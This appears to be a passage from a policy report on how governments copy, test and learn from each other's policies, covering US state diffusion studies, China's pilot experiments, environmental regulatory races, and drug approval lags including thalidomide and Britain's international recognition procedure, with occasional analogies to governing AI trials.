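DellaVigna and Kim also tested this across their data, since Medicaid is only one programme. They added survey measures of what voters in each state wanted, and used migration between states as a rough proxy for information flows. For the period since 2000, adding these measures cut the coefficient on distance from 0.22 to 0.09 and the one on vote share from 0.41 to 0.29. The coefficient on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. It should have fallen much further if states run by the same party adopted the same policies only because their voters wanted similar things.

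The study then looks at what happens when one party takes full control of a state that had divided government, which occurred 118 times between 1990 and 2020. Over the following four years, the chance of adopting a policy that leaned the new government's way rose by about 2 percentage points relative to policies that leaned the other way. Neutral policies became no more common. Before 1990, a change of control made no such difference. This is the strongest evidence in the study that party control causes adoption, since the hazard model only describes which states tend to adopt policies after which others.

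### Whether effective laws spread differently

This evidence doesn't directly show whether states copy successes, because DellaVigna and Kim had no measure of whether most of the 602 policies worked. They did have one for the policies in the economists' papers, and they sorted those policies into ones with good effects and ones with null, harmful or mixed effects.

Since 2000, party control has predicted the spread of effective and ineffective policies about equally well, with coefficients of 0.59 and 0.62 respectively. Before 2000 it predicted neither. The samples are small, with 19 effective and 18 ineffective policies in the later period.

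This comparison supports only limited conclusions. It concerns which states follow which, and a policy can spread along party lines while still spreading further because it works. The working papers also date from 2012 to 2021, but the last state to adopt one of these policies did so, on average, around 2007. Most legislators therefore could not have read the evaluations that later classed their laws as effective or not. They may have had cruder evidence, or none.

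The data also leave out repeals, which DellaVigna and Kim say are rare. Repeal is one of the clearest signs that a government has learned from its own failure or another government's. If repeals are rare, a follower that copies a bad law may be stuck with it.

### Studies that find learning

Other researchers have found better evidence that governments respond to results. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Craig Volden (2006) studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, which gave states federal money and considerable freedom over how to use it. He compared pairs of states in each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether one had changed its programme to look more like the other's. States' programmes were more likely to become like those that had succeeded in insuring poor children.

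Volden measured an outcome as well as adoptions, which makes this a closer test of the assumption behind waiting. But insurance rates also depend on jobs and wages, so a state can look successful because its economy is doing well, and other states may copy a programme that contributed little to the result.

With Charles Shipan, Volden then looked at cities. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco. On average, a city without a given restriction had a 1.5% chance of adopting it in any year. They tried to separate four reasons why one city's rule might affect another's:

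- **Learning:** the share of the state's population already living under a local rule of the same kind.
- **Competition:** the number of people in cities within ten miles that had no such rule, relative to the city's own population. A restaurant owner might fear losing smokers to these places.
- **Imitation:** whether the nearest larger city had the rule.
- **Coercion:** whether the state had its own law, and whether that law barred cities from acting.

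All four mechanisms mattered. A city's odds of adopting a rule were 49% higher when the share of its state's population under local rules was 10 percentage points higher, and about 38% higher once the model included the other three mechanisms. In that full model, the odds were 58% higher if the nearest larger city had a rule. State laws that barred local action cut the odds by 94%.

When Shipan and Volden predicted adoption from conditions two years earlier, the effect of imitation fell by nearly half, while that of learning fell by less than a quarter. This fits the idea that a city which wants to look like its larger neighbour will act quickly or not at all, whereas evidence stays useful. Bigger cities responded more to what had happened across the state and less to their nearest larger neighbour, and imitation disappeared at a population of about 1.2 million. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan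 and Volden, 2006), an earlier study of how such rules spread from cities to states, similarly found that states with more professional legislatures were better at learning from local laws. Small governments with few staff seem the most likely to copy without checking, and they also have the most to gain from somebody else's test.

However, Shipan and Volden measure only the opportunity to learn. They had no measure of how well each city's rule had worked, so they counted the people living under such rules. They defend this by pointing out that few places repealed antismoking laws and that later research found the laws effective. But if every example is a success, we cannot tell from the data whether cities would have rejected a policy that failed. The numbers would also look much the same if cities had adopted smoking bans because they were fashionable.

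Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, they told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that a municipality would send such letters by 10 percentage points. Because the mayors were chosen at random, neither shared problems nor party loyalty can explain the difference.

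So good evidence does change what some governments do. The conditions were close to ideal, with a cheap, simple policy, clear findings and someone to explain them in person. Even then, hearing about the research did not lead most of the mayors to act. The mayors also gave more weight to larger studies, as they should, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. A government that similarly ignores where an AI trial took place may copy a policy that does not work at home.

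### Why copying is weak evidence of learning

States can adopt the same policies in a pattern that looks like copying even when they don't learn from each other. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) made this point in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* by comparing two versions of a model. In both, governments choose among policies knowing their ideological position but not their practical benefits, which they may discover between the first period and the second. In one version each government learns only from its own experience, and in the other it also learns from the experience of other governments. The two versions produce such similar patterns of adoption that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

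Programmes that track prescriptions for addictive drugs may be an example of states copying what works. DellaVigna and Kim's map of their adoption shows clear geographic clusters, perhaps because legislators saw that a neighbour's programme worked. But overdoses also cluster, so neighbouring states might have independently adopted the same remedy in response to their own overdose deaths. A map of adoption dates can't distinguish between these explanations.

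Policies that have failed elsewhere provide the most useful test of whether a state learns from others or only from its own experience. A state that learns from others should drop its plan for such a policy before trying it, while a state that learns only from itself will go ahead and repeat the mistake. Researchers find these cases hard to collect because a legislature that decides against a bill often leaves little trace.

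Volden and colleagues also wrote that "systematic evidence that governments learn from one another has been limited". Gilardi (2010) thought this might be too pessimistic, but agreed that earlier studies had struggled to distinguish learning from competition and imitation. The Brazilian experiment has since shown that governments can learn from evidence, but it is much less certain how often they do so without a researcher's help.

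### China's pilots and where they take place

A central government can avoid the free-riding that worries theorists of federalism by ordering some places to test a policy, rewarding the officials who do it well, and applying the results everywhere. China has done this on a larger scale than almost any other country. A ministry issues guidelines, a few provinces, cities or counties try the policy, and the ministry then decides whether to extend it more widely, or "from point to surface" in the Chinese phrase.

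Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020, including 76 that ministries started in 2013. About 54% of the completed experiments became national policy. The rest did not, even though the central government had thought them promising enough to try, which suggests that the pilots screen out some policies. However, the government rarely cancelled failures openly. Most just stopped expanding, so an outsider looking for lessons would find the successes much more easily.

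For a pilot to predict how a policy will work nationwide, its test sites should resemble the rest of the country. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body that coordinates many pilots, tells ministries to choose "fairly representative" sites. Wang and Yang compared income per head at the test sites with income elsewhere in the year before each experiment. In 81% of the experiments the test sites were richer on average, and in half of all experiments the gap was too large to put down to chance. For example, China tested carbon trading in five major cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, and in Guangdong and Hubei provinces, all among the most developed places in the country.

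A pilot run only in rich counties can make a policy look better than it would be if applied everywhere. Suppose a policy costs 8 per county and brings benefits of 10 in rich counties and 4 in poor ones, and that half of all counties are rich. The pilot would show a net gain of 2 per county. Applied everywhere, the policy would bring average benefits of 7, a net loss of 1 per county.

Wang and Yang found little support for two possible good reasons for starting in rich places. The first is that rich places may have the staff to carry out a complicated policy properly, but the bias towards them was slightly larger for simple experiments than for complicated ones. The second is that the government may already have decided on the policy and want a smooth start, but the bias was larger for policies without a timetable for national adoption, where the government presumably had most to learn.

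Politics explains more. Local officials who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, and cities took part in more experiments when their leaders had good promotion prospects. When a new minister took office, provinces where that minister had once worked received 29% more experiments from the ministry. Places with recent unrest received fewer. Wang and Yang estimate that conflicting incentives between levels of government account for nearly half of the bias towards richer sites. Sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments could volunteer.

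Governments that volunteered also run most AI trials, including Utah's. DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that richer American states adopt policies first, but a state that volunteers to test an AI system may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as how enthusiastic its officials are.

### Extra effort during the trial

The second distortion is that local officials work hard to make a pilot succeed. Wang and Yang compared each county's spending across policy areas and over time, which controlled for some counties being richer and some years being better overall. When a county joined an experiment, its spending in the relevant area rose by about 5%, and by more where leaders had stronger hopes of promotion. Counties outside the trial showed no such increase when the policy later went national, so the pilot had tested the policy with extra money that the rest of the country did not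 spend.

Similarly, a state that copied Utah's permission for a prescribing chatbot but not the doctors' reviews would be adopting something Utah had not yet tested.

A careful central government could correct for both distortions by discounting results from rich, well-funded sites. Wang and Yang found that China's central government does not fully do this, as experiments in richer places were substantially more likely to become national policy. Better policies might happen to be tested in richer places, so they looked for cases of good luck that were unrelated to a policy's quality.

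Chinese counties raise money by converting farmland for development, and the amount depends partly on how much of their land is flat enough to build on and partly on interest rates. Wang and Yang found that when these factors gave a test site a windfall during an experiment, the policy was more likely to be adopted nationally. The same was true when a change of local leader during the trial brought in someone with more to gain from its success. In both cases, the central government seems to have given the policy credit for good fortune. The journal version of their paper (2025) keeps this conclusion and describes the government as "not fully sophisticated" in how it reads the results.

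The mistake also affects who benefits. Once a policy goes national, places that resemble the test sites gain substantially more than others, so pilots in rich areas tend to produce policies that suit rich areas.

These findings cover only experiments that a central ministry had endorsed, so they exclude local ideas that never got that far. They also do not show that China would have done better without pilots. A biased test can still reveal that a policy fails even under favourable conditions, but it is a much less reliable basis for adopting one. The same is true of an AI trial that a keen government runs with a well-funded company.

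### Rivalry between Chinese officials

Most Chinese policies begin locally, before any ministry takes them up. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policy keywords through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new policy ideas came from local governments, and roughly two-thirds of those spread to several other cities within three years. Cities were free to copy each other, much as American states are.

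Luo and colleagues found that the rate at which other cities adopted a policy fell by about 40% immediately after the official who created it moved to another job. They infer that officials promote their own policies to earn political credit. The move did not change the policy's quality, so a policy that had spread on its results alone should have kept spreading at the same rate.

Cities were also less likely to learn from each other when their leaders were of similar age and background and so competed for the same promotions. Luo and colleagues give the example of car licence plates, which Shanghai rations by auction and Beijing by lottery. In Callander and Harstad's model, a tournament between districts can encourage them to run more tests. Competition for promotion seems to have done that in China, but it also made officials less willing to use a rival's results.

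Since 2013 the central government has taken more control, which should help good policies spread despite these rivalries. The average central directive now reaches nearly three times as many cities as before, and local governments are twice as likely to copy its wording exactly. But Luo and colleagues estimate that industrial policies from the centre match local industry and investment 18–22% less well than others, and that the costs of centralisation exceed its benefits by more than four to one. In some provinces with little wind, officials followed central orders and built wind farms that cannot cover their costs.

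## Do governments undercut each other? Pollution rules in US states

A government may also copy its neighbour because it fears losing business. If Utah's permissions attracted AI companies, Idaho might loosen its own rules without waiting to see how Utah's patients fared. If many governments reacted this way, there would be a race to the bottom and too much early deployment.

For decades, economists and political scientists have tested for such races in American pollution control. The federal government sets minimum standards, and state agencies do most of the enforcement. In 2003 they carried out 96% of the inspections under the Clean Water Act, as Konisky notes in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007). A state that wants to attract a factory can therefore send fewer inspectors, even though it can't lower the federal standard.

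In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) write that a regulatory race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. They surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules and found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

### Whether polluting firms move

Studies up to the mid-1990s mostly found that environmental rules had little effect on where firms built plants. Many compared places at a single point in time, which can hide an effect because a state may have strict rules precisely because it has a lot of industry. Later studies followed the same places over time and found larger effects, according to Millimet's survey *Environmental Federalism* (2013).

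Some of these studies rely on the Clean Air Act, under which counties have faced stricter regulation since 1972 if their air fails a federal standard. Becker and Henderson found that the stricter rules reduced the expected number of new plants in four polluting industries by 26–45%. Greenstone estimated that counties under these rules lost about 600,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, relative to other counties.

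These losses were concentrated in the dirtiest industries. For most firms, pollution control is a small part of total costs, and they choose where to build for other reasons. Henderson and Millimet found that stricter rules had no overall effect on the size of state economies. A state therefore has much more reason to worry about losing a chemical plant than about losing most other employers.

### How states respond to their rivals

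To find out whether governments act on such worries, researchers estimate an equation of this form:

strictness in a state = δ × (average strictness of its rivals) + other influences

The other influences include the state's income, politics and unemployment, lasting differences between states, and anything that affects every state equally in a given year. If δ is above zero, states tend to tighten and loosen together. That alone isn't evidence of a race, because a state that imitates its neighbours will tighten with them as readily as it loosens with them. In a race to the bottom, a state should respond much more when its rivals loosen or are already laxer than when they tighten. It should also respond most to the states that compete with it for the same firms.

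Three studies looked for this asymmetry by comparing how states respond to stricter and laxer rivals. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), as summarised by Millimet, used firms' spending on pollution control, divided by the amount expected for the state's mix of industries, because firms in a state full of chemical plants will spend a lot under almost any rules. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, and Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, used records of what state agencies did.

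| | Fredriksson and Millimet | Woods | Konisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure of strictness** | Spending on pollution control, adjusted for industry | Violations and stop-work orders per surface mine | Inspections and punitive actions under three federal pollution laws |
| **States** | 48 | 23 | 48 |
| **Years** | 1977–94 | 1987–99 | 1985–2000 |
| **Do states respond to stricter rivals?** | Yes | No | Yes |
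| **Do states respond to laxer rivals?** | No | Yes | Yes |

Fredriksson and Millimet's result looks more like a race to the top. States with laxer rules than their neighbours responded when those neighbours changed their rules, within about two years for adjoining states and five years for more distant ones, while stricter states did not respond.

Woods found the pattern you would expect from a race to the bottom. A mining company can't move a coal seam, but it can choose which state to mine next, so a state may fear that strict inspectors will drive investment elsewhere. The number of violations is an imperfect measure of how strict inspectors are, because it also depends on how well the mines follow the rules.

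Konisky found that states responded strongly in both directions. When rivals' enforcement rose by 10%, a state's own rose by 5–15%, a δ of 0.5 to 1.5 in percentage terms.

The size of δ matters because each state's response prompts another. Suppose that two states compete only with each other, and one cuts inspections by 1% for its own reasons. If δ is 0.5, the other cuts by 0.5%, the first responds with a further 0.25%, and so on until the cuts total about 1.3% and 0.7%. If δ is 0.9, they total about 5.3% and 4.7%. If δ is 1 or more, the cuts would keep growing without limit, which is a reason to doubt the top of Konisky's range. A large δ also magnifies increases in inspections, so it can strengthen enforcement as easily as weaken it. Konisky's thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (2006), reports that some states weakened their enforcement in response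 to competition while others strengthened it.

If fear of losing firms explains these responses, the states with the most to lose should respond most. In his paper on state susceptibility, Konisky compared states within each of eight economic regions. He expected stronger responses from states whose economies were small, slow-growing, highly polluting or dependent on industries that can easily move. Only size seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest. In several comparisons, the only states that responded were those with the least to fear from competition. These results are hard to reconcile with a race to the bottom, even though states clearly pay attention to each other.

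### What officials say about competition

Konisky also surveyed senior managers in state environmental agencies in 2005, and about a third of the 1,459 he contacted replied. Millimet reports that more than 60% said other states' actions influenced their own state's. Almost 60% said concern about the effect on industry played a fairly or very important role in discouraging stricter standards, and a little over 25% said it played such a role in decisions to allow more pollution.

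Competition may therefore stop states from tightening their rules more often than it makes them loosen them. A study that looks only for falling standards would miss this effect. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found, for example, that economic competition between states helped to spread "No More Stringent" laws, which bar state environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires.

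Officials may also match their neighbours' standards for reasons unrelated to firms. In a 1996 survey by Engel, state regulators agreed strongly that their standards should be about as strict as those of neighbouring states. Voters can judge a government by comparing it with its neighbours, so a government that matches its neighbours is harder to criticise. Millimet thinks this "yardstick competition" may explain more of the pattern than competition for investment does.

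### When Washington stepped back

In the early 1980s Ronald Reagan's administration gave states more responsibility for pollution control and cut their federal grants. If states had been eager to undercut each other, pollution should have got worse. List and Gerking found no evidence that emissions of sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides rose. Firms' spending on pollution control rose in some industries and fell in others. Levinson found that states responded to each other's rules both before and after 1981, but found little sign that they responded more strongly once they had more freedom.

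These results are evidence against a dramatic collapse in standards. But Levinson pointed out that emissions can fall while rules remain laxer than would be best for the country as a whole. Federal minimum standards also limited how far any state could relax its rules.

Even states that don't compete for firms can allow too much pollution if they ignore the harm it does across their borders, as the districts in Cai and Treisman's model do. Sigman found that water quality fell by 4% downstream of states that took over enforcement of the Clean Water Act from the federal government. Banzhaf and Chupp simulated the American electricity industry. Compared with an ideal policy that accounted for all the damage, a uniform national policy reduced social welfare by 0.2%, while letting each state consider only its own residents reduced it by 31.5%. In that industry, cross-border harm was a far stronger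 reason for a national rule than differences between states were for local rules.

### How shared shocks can look like a race

Shared problems can look like rivalry between states, just as they can look like learning. Suppose a recession squeezes state budgets, and inspections fall by 10% across the country but by 20% in Ohio and Michigan, which rely heavily on manufacturing. Even after researchers subtract the national average for that year, both states will show an extra fall of 10 percentage points at the same time, as though one had undercut the other.

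Research on state taxes suggests that how a study models states' responses can reverse its result. Taxes on capital have fallen over the long run, and most published studies had found that states lowered theirs when others did. *Tax Competition among U.S. States* (2017) used a model that allowed for delays in states' responses and for national shocks that affect some states more than others. In this model, states seemed to be "riding on a seesaw", with one state's tax tending to rise when others' fell. When either allowance was left out, states again appeared to follow each other's cuts. The long fall in tax rates would then result from states reacting to the same events at the same time.

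The pollution studies have some protection against this mistake. Konisky, for instance, used rivals' income, population, density and urbanisation to predict how much they would enforce the law, then estimated how a state responded to that predicted enforcement. This helps separate a response to rivals from other things neighbouring states have in common. But it works only if the rivals' characteristics don't affect the state's enforcement in some other way. A regional slump that lowers incomes in several states and cuts all their budgets would break that assumption. A positive δ is therefore weaker evidence of strategy than it first appears.

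### Why strict car rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules can spread because firms want access to a large market, the opposite of a race to the bottom. This is known as the California effect, after the state that has led on car emission standards since the early 1970s. A carmaker can't escape those standards by moving its factory, because they apply to cars sold in California. Giving up such a large market would usually cost more than building cleaner cars. Once a company has designed cleaner cars, it may want other places to adopt the same standard, so that it can sell one model everywhere and rivals can't undercut it with dirtier ones.

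Governments without car factories also have an incentive to be strict, because firms and workers elsewhere bear much of the cost. By 1965 several states had adopted strict emission rules or were preparing to, and the car industry supported the first federal law on vehicle pollution. According to the history that Millimet cites, the industry was worried about the state rules and did not particularly want to reduce pollution.

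Product rules that differ between states can be expensive, as the example of petrol shows. American states came to require at least 15 different fuel specifications. Chakravorty and colleagues estimated that a state's wholesale petrol price would rise by at least 14% if it switched from the fuel its neighbours used to one that none of them used. Such costs give firms a reason to want a common rule, though a lax one might suit them as well as a strict one.

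The California effect doesn't extend to every kind of pollution rule. Fredriksson and Millimet tested for it in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (2002), using states' overall spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994. They found at best a minor role for California, and even its immediate neighbours did not seem to follow it. This is consistent with Vogel's argument, because their data covered manufacturing plants, and a Nevada factory can sell its goods in California without meeting California's rules for factories.

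Trade can also spread strict standards between countries. In *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, Saikawa discusses research that links countries' adoption of ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, to their major export markets. Similarly, Davies and Naughton found in a study of 139 countries that a 10% increase in the number of environmental agreements a country's neighbours had joined raised its own number by about 1.5%. Countries responded mainly to ratifications by members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

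### Where firms produce and where they sell

Governments are most likely to loosen a rule if it applies where a firm produces, the firm can easily produce elsewhere, and compliance is a large part of its costs. Strict rules are most likely to spread if they apply where a firm sells and the market is too big to give up. A small state's strict rules seldom spread this way, because firms can stop selling there at little cost.

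AI developers meet some of the conditions for both patterns. They can move research and testing more easily than a chemical company can move a plant, so governments may undercut each other on rules that depend on where a company develops a model, even if its threats to relocate aren't serious. But developers also want customers in large markets such as the EU, where a rule covering every model on sale is harder to avoid. However, software is easier to vary between markets than a car engine. A developer can withhold a feature in one country and offer it in another, so it has less reason to want the strict rule everywhere.

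## Medicines: relying on another country's approval

A drug company, like a carmaker, has to meet the rules of every country where it sells. A government that decides on a new medicine later than others can see how it has affected patients elsewhere. For more than half a century, doctors and economists have tried to measure what patients gain and lose from such delays.

### Thalidomide

The best-known case for waiting is thalidomide. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched it in 1957 as a safer sedative than barbiturates, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries (Vargesson 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). The drug caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 children. Two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, confirmed the link in 1961.

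About 5,000 of the children were West German, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The drug was on sale in Britain from 1958 to 1961 and harmed about 2,000 babies there, around half of whom died within months. A British compensation trust was still supporting 467 survivors in 2015, when Newbronner, Glendinning and colleagues (2019) surveyed them for *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*.

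The United States did not approve thalidomide during those years and had about 17 known cases. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said in an oral history published by the FDA that ten cases came from pills that Merrell, the American company seeking approval, had supplied for trials, and at least seven from pills obtained overseas. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant. Kelsey recalled that Merrell had told many of the doctors not to bother much about keeping records, so much of this "trial" was early deployment without any testing.

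The American delay was not a strategy to let Europe go first. By law, an application was approved automatically unless the FDA found fault with it within 60 days. Kelsey was new to the agency, and her supervisors assigned her the thalidomide application in September 1960 because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

Two scientists besides Kelsey raised concerns that contributed to the delay. A chemist found mistakes and unresolved questions in the translated German documents, and a pharmacologist asked how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

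Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. European labels already warned of this, but the FDA had held the application for months without knowing it. Kelsey and her colleagues reasoned that a drug that could harm an adult's nerves within months might also harm an unborn child. They asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, but the company had almost none. The FDA had still not approved thalidomide in November 1961, when Grünenthal withdrew the drug. Kelsey later said that the agency's objections had been "really on theoretical grounds".

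By a crude estimate, thalidomide would have harmed roughly 4,000 American children if the FDA had approved it at the first deadline, in November 1960. The estimate applies West Germany's average yearly rate of harm to the United States, which had a little over three times the population. It assumes Americans would have used the drug for about one year, compared with four in West Germany.

Thalidomide was causing a rise in birth defects in Germany, but for years nobody connected the two. Merrell's representative had argued that so many Europeans were taking the drug that any problem in pregnancy would already have come to light.

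Waiting can also help the countries that went first, because a population without the drug provides a comparison. H. Weicker, who was investigating the German cases, wrote to ask American hospitals whether they had seen a similar rise. Only one centre had, in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city. Because Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, the low American numbers seemed to be evidence that the drug was not the cause, when they were actually evidence that it was.

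### The drug lag

Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Critics soon blamed the law for a "drug lag", in which Americans got new medicines later than patients elsewhere.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the first full estimate of the law's costs in 1973. American companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman compared consumers' gains from having fewer ineffective drugs with their losses from effective drugs that never reached them, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine. He also found that ineffective drugs were as common as before.

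Comparing the years before and after a law cannot show what would have happened without it. The number of new drugs fell abruptly, from 44 a year in 1959–62 to 17 in 1963–66, so a gradual shortage of discoveries is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Peltzman's estimate also covers more than the harm from waiting. If a strict law stops a company from developing a drug at all, no other country can try it first.

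William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, which helps to rule out causes that affected both countries. *Regulation and Drug Development*, by Wardell and Lasagna (American Enterprise Institute), covers 180 drugs in nine fields of medicine that reached either market from 1962 to 1971.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Drugs sold in both countries that arrived here first** | 43 | 25 |
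| **Average lead for those drugs** | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| **Drugs sold only here by the end of 1971** | 77 | 21 |

Another 14 drugs arrived in both countries in the same year. Some drugs reached the United States very late, including rifampin, an important tuberculosis treatment that 50 other countries got first.

Wardell and Lasagna also tried to estimate deaths, because a count of drugs doesn't measure health. Britain had approved a sleeping pill much safer in overdose than barbiturates, and the United States approved a similar one five years later. They calculated that sedatives and sleeping pills had accidentally killed at least 3,700 Americans in those five years. In New Zealand, where officials had endorsed the new drug, it made up a third of sleeping pill prescriptions, so they inferred that earlier approval and active promotion could have prevented a third of the American deaths,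 or about 1,200.

That inference assumes the people who died would have switched to the safer pill as readily as everyone else. Merrell had also promoted thalidomide as a sleeping pill that was hard to overdose on. In 1960 a regulator could not have told from this advantage alone whether a new sedative would save lives or cause a disaster.

Wardell and Lasagna also looked for harms that Americans had avoided. They found two drugs that Britain had withdrawn or restricted and a disinfectant that caused skin ulcers when used on nappies, and judged the total damage to be small. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. But the decade they studied began just after thalidomide and included no comparable disaster. If such disasters are rare and enormous, a decade without one will make waiting look harmful even if it does more good than harm in the long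 run.

An early start is also worth little if the drug turns out not to help. Wardell and Lasagna wrote that Britain's four-year lead with the cholesterol drug clofibrate was a distinct advantage if the drug prevented vascular disease. They noted that a large American trial had since failed to support its use in people who had already had a heart attack.

Their work and Peltzman's met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from policymakers, according to a 1977 essay hosted by the Cato Institute. The essay points out that the right balance depends partly on values, which better data cannot settle.

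The lag persisted long after the first studies. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, put the lag at 1.9 years in both halves of the period, with the longest lag, 5.1 years, for respiratory drugs. Delay does the most harm when a disease is spreading fast, and *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

### How Britain uses other countries' reviews

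Britain now often approves medicines later than other jurisdictions. Wang, Zhang and Uddin found in *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure* that 11 of 14 innovative medicines Britain approved by relying on another regulator's review had reached the EU first. Reliance is meant to shorten this kind of delay while keeping the protection of a review.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medicines regulator, opened the procedure in January 2024. The agency accepts approvals from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, and the EU and its close neighbours. The September 2025 version of MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* requires the first regulator to have done its own full review, which excludes emergency approvals and approvals that relied on another regulator's. The product must have the same ingredients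 and form, and must normally come from the same group of companies.

The company first completes an eligibility form, which helps determine whether the application takes a shorter or longer route. It then submits the evidence the first regulator saw, every version of that regulator's assessment, and the questions and answers from the review. The assessment must be unredacted except for personal information. The company also lists any differences between the two applications and discloses whether another recognised regulator has refused or suspended the product.

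| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| **Age of the first approval** | Up to 2 years | Usually up to 10 years |
| **Kinds of application** | Those with none of the complications in the next column | First drug of a new class, gene or cell therapy, conditional approval, main trials without a comparison group, factories the first regulator did not assess |
| **Time limit** | 60 days | 110 days, plus a pause of up to 60 days |
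| **Median time, September 2026** | 60 days | 109 days |

MHRA makes what it calls a targeted assessment instead of repeating the whole review. This covers matters such as whether the factories meet its standards and whether the risk management plan suits British patients. MHRA can still refuse the application. If serious objections remain at the end of Route A, the application may move to Route B, and from there to the ordinary 210-day timetable. In July 2026 MHRA added guidance on the procedure's scope and on when it can extend these deadlines.

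The agency had approved its first drug under the procedure, a bone cancer treatment, by early March 2024 (Eglovitch, 2024, *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*). By May 2025 it had decided 456 applications, only 25 of them for new active substances. Wang and colleagues found that new substances on Route B took an average of 184 days. That is well over the 110-day limit, but it equals the limit plus a full 60-day pause and the 14 days allowed for initial checks.

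The agency has since reported that it decided 96% of recognition applications on time between April and September (MHRA, 2026). A trade body for makers of generic drugs told Pharmacy Business that 85% of applications based on EU approvals finish in under three months.

But reliance doesn't always save time. In September 2026 the median full national review of a new active substance took 86 days, compared with 109 days on Route B. One month's figures may cover only a few drugs, and companies don't choose their routes at random. The gain is clearer for established medicines, such as generics, whose national reviews took a median of 200 days.

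Eleven of the 14 drugs reached the EU first, but all 11 applications relied on the EU regulator's decision, so Britain could hardly have approved them much earlier. The other three relied on American or Canadian decisions, and Britain approved those before the EU did. A faster review can't help patients while a company delays applying or the health service decides whether to pay.

### Fewer trials or fewer reviews

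In Callander and Harstad's model, a government that can copy its neighbour's success has less reason to run its own test. Relying on another country's approval doesn't weaken the incentive to test medicines in the same way, because companies run the trials and need them for the first approval. A company that can use the same trials to enter more countries has more to gain from running them. The MHRA also does not recognise approvals that themselves relied on another regulator, so every drug it approves through recognition has had at least one full review.

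When one regulator relies on another's approval, a medicine gets fewer independent reviews. Suppose a full review misses one serious flaw in ten. Two independent full reviews would both miss one in 100. If the second regulator instead does a lighter check that catches only half of such flaws, the two would miss five in 100. The real difference is probably smaller, because regulators reading the same trials tend to miss the same things. But a second review can still help, as it did when Kelsey and her colleagues noticed gaps in the evidence with no better data than anyone else had.

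The MHRA's rules require a full review by the first regulator, so reliance under them would not have repeated the thalidomide disaster. West Germany had no effective drug law and had done no such review. The greater danger today is that a company will seek its first approval from whichever recognised regulator is most lenient. The short list of regulators and the duty to disclose refusals both guard against this. The procedure also depends on some agencies keeping enough expert staff to do full reviews, and a country that always relies on others does nothing to maintain that expertise.

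### Watching for side effects

Even a good trial can miss a rare side effect, so a country that decides on a drug later also needs reports on patients who took it after approval. The United States once relied heavily on other countries for these reports. Its doctors reported few side effects, while Britain had 80 part-time physicians following up selected cases. When the FDA warned in 1966 and 1969 that contraceptive pills could cause blood clots, it relied entirely on studies from Britain and Scandinavia, according to Wardell and Lasagna.

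Such reports help only if another country acts on them. In the 1960s deaths from asthma rose sharply in Britain, probably because patients were overusing their inhalers. Australia had issued a warning three years before Britain responded, and Britain could have saved lives by heeding it sooner. Under MHRA's procedure, the company must now tell MHRA without delay if the first regulator decides that a drug's benefits no longer outweigh its risks.

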